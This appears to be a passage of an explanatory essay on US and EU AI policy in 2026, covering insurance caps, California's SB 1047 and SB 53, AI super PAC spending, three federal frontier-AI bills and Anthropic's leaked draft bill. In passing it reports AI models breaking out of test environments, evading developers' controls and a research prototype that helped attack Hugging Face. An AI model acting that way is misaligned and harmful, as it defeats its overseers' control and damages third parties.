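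However, premiums are only a rough guide to risk. They include costs, profit and a margin for uncertainty, and a company that sells tests along with insurance has an interest in making customers worry. Most policies also cap payouts far below the worst losses that developers describe. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering setting aside money from investors to pay legal claims.

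Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, Nolan reports. Losses above the insured limit fall first on the company. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could pay for many accidents that insurers would refuse to cover.

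An AI developer might not be able to pay for the worst damage its systems could cause. Amodei has warned that a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If Anthropic's own agents did $500 billion of damage and the company could raise only $300 billion, its shareholders could lose their whole investment but would not have to pay the remaining $200 billion. The victims would bear that loss, and neither the insurer's premium nor the share price would have reflected it.

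## How the differences shape AI law and politics

Shareholders have little reason to prevent damage that their company could never afford to pay for, so the job falls largely to lawmakers. The US Congress has produced many proposals but no law on frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Congress is often slow, but these bills also divide people because they would settle questions the groups already disagree on.

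### From a perception gap to a policy dispute

The risks people fear most affect what they want a law to cover. People worried about fraud or biased decisions will want rules on how businesses use AI, however small the model, while those worried about loss of control will want rules for a few frontier developers, including for models that those companies never release.

Lawmakers also have to decide who must prove what. Suppose tests of a new model are inconclusive and everyone accepts a 5% chance that it will cause a disaster. The developer can't release the model if it has to show that the chance is below 1%, but it can if the government has to show that a disaster is more likely than not in order to block it. People who agree on the 5% can still disagree about the burden of proof.

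Who people want to test AI depends partly on whom they trust. Pew found that most university experts and most of the public had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, which is a reason to want government inspectors. People who doubt that officials understand the technology may prefer private auditors.

The groups also differ over how long to wait for evidence. If AI failures resemble the CrowdStrike outage, as Mark Malek expects, waiting does fairly little harm, because companies recover and lawmakers learn which rules would have helped. Paul Christiano thinks a single failure could be permanent, in which case a law that requires proof of disaster would come too late. But early rules can delay useful products as soon as they take effect, and they may target a danger that never appears.

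### California's SB 1047

All four disputes came up in the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Google, Meta and OpenAI, which argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic objected to an early version that let the state punish a company before any harm had occurred. After amendments, it said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some from OpenAI, urged the governor to sign it. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored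 the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, not by whether people used them in risky settings, and warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous. His objection makes sense if the main danger comes from how people use AI, but less sense if it comes from a highly capable system escaping control, since the largest models were the most likely to be that capable.

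A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It is much less strict than SB 1047, and companies that had fought the earlier bill found it easier to accept. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, won a seat in Congress in November 2026.

### Campaign money and the November elections

By then, people with money in AI had begun spending heavily on elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national standard. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna,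 gave another $25 million.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's affiliated non-profit. But the non-profit is not allowed to spend the company's donations on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Gage also lists OpenAI employees among the donors to a group allied with Public First, so people at OpenAI were funding both sides.

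Estimates of total spending depend on which groups the trackers count. Sataua gives $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Gage gives $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more restraint. By Gage's count, supporters of regulation spent about 60% more than their opponents in these races.

By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million, or 42% of their primary spending, on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th District. Public First backed him and Leading the Future opposed him. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

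After that, the industry spent its money much less openly. Sledge found that only about 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers took this as a sign that the groups knew how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent roughly $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. That money could hardly change who won, but it may have bought goodwill with people who were certain to be in Congress.

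Its most expensive contested race was for the Senate in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews called the candidate it supported "Data Center Darline". These were some of the results:

| Candidate | Main AI backer | Approximate spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (Republican), South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (Republican), Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future network | $590,000 | Lost |
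| Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future network | $260,000 | Won |
| Scott Singer (Republican), Florida's 25th District | Public First network | $857,000 | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (Republican), Nebraska Senate | Public First network | $274,000 | Won |

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and the Democrats Public First supported won, while most of the Republicans it supported lost. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican, although Public First had spent three times as much. Ricketts, a Republican, won, but his opponent was an independent.

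The same caution applies to two groups that campaigned against politicians they saw as friendly to the AI industry. Gage counts 11 targets, all defeated, but this counts Jon Husted twice because he was on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten politicians were Republicans in a very bad year for their party, and Gage warns that nobody can easily separate the effect of the money from the Democratic wave.

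Leading the Future's funds began at around $100 million and stood at just over $20 million when the campaign ended, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The election results only partly support his claim. Money could not rescue Republican candidates in 2026, but donors may also be paying to influence how bills are written, which election results don't measure.

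### The three bills before Congress

In December 2026, Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would work very differently in practice:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
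|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main safeguard | Outside evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, including for models used only internally |
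| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | The regulator could require them |
| View of risk it suits best | Companies can manage the danger if outsiders check their work | A released model could do great harm, so doubtful cases should wait | The danger can begin inside the company, before release |

The last row is an interpretation, and a bill's sponsor may fear more than the bill covers. Schiff, for example, writes of an "existential threat to humankind" and describes rogue agents as "science fiction come to life" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Yet a rule requiring approval before release would not by itself have stopped the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

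The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing what Christiano and Evan Hubinger fear. It would let the government require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

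Its sponsors give more practical reasons. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs points out that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three bills, thinks developers should show that "they’ve done their homework" before their AI is widely used. Someone could accept either reason for putting the burden of proof on developers without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

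Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Amodei's botnet forecast covers the period to September 2027, when only the government's power to issue emergency orders would be in force. Such a delay is normal for a regulator that has to hire staff and write standards, and it is reasonable if AI develops slowly. If the more worried developers are right, most of the law could take effect too late to address the danger that prompted it.

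None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although overriding state laws was central to the debate six months earlier. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

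The dispute over state laws is also partly about risk. An investor who thinks regulation is a greater danger than AI will see 50 sets of state rules as the worst outcome. A safety advocate who expects Congress to pass a weak law will see the states as a backup. Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, and said it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" while giving developers clear rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan is still talking to him, but he has not joined the revised bill.

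Congress ends on 3 January, and its unfinished bills lapse with it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

### Anthropic's leaked bill and Amodei's plan

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

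These conditions would exclude most present social harms. If criminals used a model to steal $500 from each of a million pensioners, the loss would be $500 million, half the threshold, and ordinary fraud is not one of the three causes.

The conditions would also make it hard to act on the fears of Anthropic's own staff. The extinction Hubinger fears would be far beyond the threshold, but the government would have to convince a court before it could block a model, and the court might well refuse to call a risk spread over a decade imminent. If the government waited until the danger was plainly imminent, it might have little time left to argue its case.

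Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He also feared that Congress would lose interest in the subject after passing a weak law. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June, but agreed to rewrite a part that would override some state laws, saying the wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

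One argument for a high threshold for blocking a model is that officials who could block any model they disliked might do so for political reasons or to help a favoured company, and a court would be a check on them. That matters to anyone who fears government misuse of AI as much as AI itself. But a law could provide that check by letting a company appeal after the government has acted, without requiring proof of imminent disaster beforehand.

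Six weeks later, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a considerably stronger plan. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training as well as the release or use of a model. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

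The faster AI improves, the more the waiting period would slow it. If a company needs three months to build each new generation of models, a three-month wait would double the cycle to six months and halve the pace. If AI sped up the research so that a generation took only one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to four months, and progress would be a quarter as fast as without the wait. The rule would have these effects provided that regulators could tell when a model was "much stronger" and when a company had begun using it for research.

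David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Requiring every developer to wait between model generations could help the leading companies stay ahead. A wait that applied only to much stronger models would instead fall mainly on the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up.

Sacks attacked the November plan, while the safety groups attacked the October draft. Both could be right even about a single law, because a rule can cost enough to burden small companies and still be too weak to stop a dangerous model. This could happen if it demands a lot of paperwork but keeps the government from acting until disaster is close.

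### The president, the Senate and the courts

Some politicians have gone much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). A ban makes sense to people who think superintelligence cannot be made safe, or that society should not take the risk even if safety might be possible. It would not address the present harms that worry others on the left, and lawmakers would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it.

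Republicans don't share one position either. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for much of this legislation, said he supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley joined Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

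President Trump has shifted back and forth on AI risk and regulation. He called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, then announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

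His administration has been stricter than that last remark suggests. The task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect make the administration's current approach official. As with the companies, the administration's actions are a better guide than any one statement. But the president can drop an informal arrangement whenever he changes his mind, while Congress would have to repeal a law.

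Congress is still debating, but California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Such lawsuits appeal to people who would rather punish actual harm than regulate possible harm. But a company's own warnings can help show that it foresaw the danger, so executives who expect to be sued may say less about risk just when lawmakers most need to hear about it.

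In another case, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers then pay the same price for something worse. A customer who thinks the risk from AI is small has good reason to see a joint slowdown that way.

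The suit bears on the weakest point in the developers' position, which is that they say no company can safely slow down alone, but the law may punish them for slowing down together. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman thinks safety work can go ahead without one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the pace of AI development by law, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but Sacks calls that sort of law regulatory capture.

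### Where the groups agree

People with very different fears support outside testing. Amodei and Altman have promised evaluators access to their companies. All three bills rely on outside evaluators, as did Anthropic's leaked draft, and the White House is demanding auditors. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which worries about extinction, as well as Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

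Reporting incidents to the government is popular for similar reasons. An insurer could use the reports to set prices, a hospital could learn which agents to avoid, and a safety researcher could look for early signs of loss of control. All three can support reporting without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a similar consensus is emerging on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

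Agreement breaks down over what should happen after a bad result. The leaked bill would require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, so a similar attack could end before the report was due. A prompt report could still prevent the next one, but only if someone had the authority to act on it.

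ARI and its allies want the government to set binding safety standards, which they call the minimum they would accept. The FRONTIER Act fails that condition, though it meets another by leaving stronger state laws alone. Many investors and some developers worry that binding standards would write today's methods into law while the technology changes. They prefer disclosure and testing requirements, which companies can update more easily.

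The groups also disagree over who should pay the evaluators. The leaked bill would let a developer pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This would stop a company from offering a bonus for a pass, but an evaluator that failed a large customer might still lose next year's contract. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on developers for contracts. But they might be hard to hire, since AI companies pay far more than the government can, and a president who thinks the danger is a hoax could tell them to be lenient.

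### What the public wants and what has become law

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast and that the government should keep it under human control. Yet no federal law requires a frontier model to pass a safety test before release. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but these rely mostly on published plans and incident reports.

This gap doesn't prove that companies have bought Congress. Voters who want tighter rules seldom rank AI among their top concerns, so lawmakers have risked little by doing nothing. That may be changing. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question mentioned AI and combined it with data centres, so the result doesn't show that most voters would have named AI unprompted.

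The frontier bills also do little to address the public's worry over jobs, since all three deal mainly with dangerous models. The June draft would require disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but this would not prevent the layoffs. A law could make loss of control much less likely and still disappoint most of the people who told pollsters they were worried about AI.

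The European Union acted earlier, changing its AI Act during negotiations to cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models now have to assess serious risks and report incidents. European leaders have since become more worried about competitiveness, which was the focus of their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin in November 2026. The president of the European Commission said Europe needed at least €500 billion to achieve technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). CSIS describes a similar shift in international meetings since 2023, from safety towards investment and adoption. Governments that fear dependence on American or Chinese companies have a reason to regulate their own less strictly.

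American voters have had the most direct say over data centres. In November they voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, with the only exception in Harwood, North Dakota. People in both parties share concerns about electricity prices, water and the small number of permanent jobs, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results probably overstate opposition nationwide. They also regulate buildings rather than models, so a town that rejects a data centre can protect its own water supply but can't stop the developer from building elsewhere and training the same model there.
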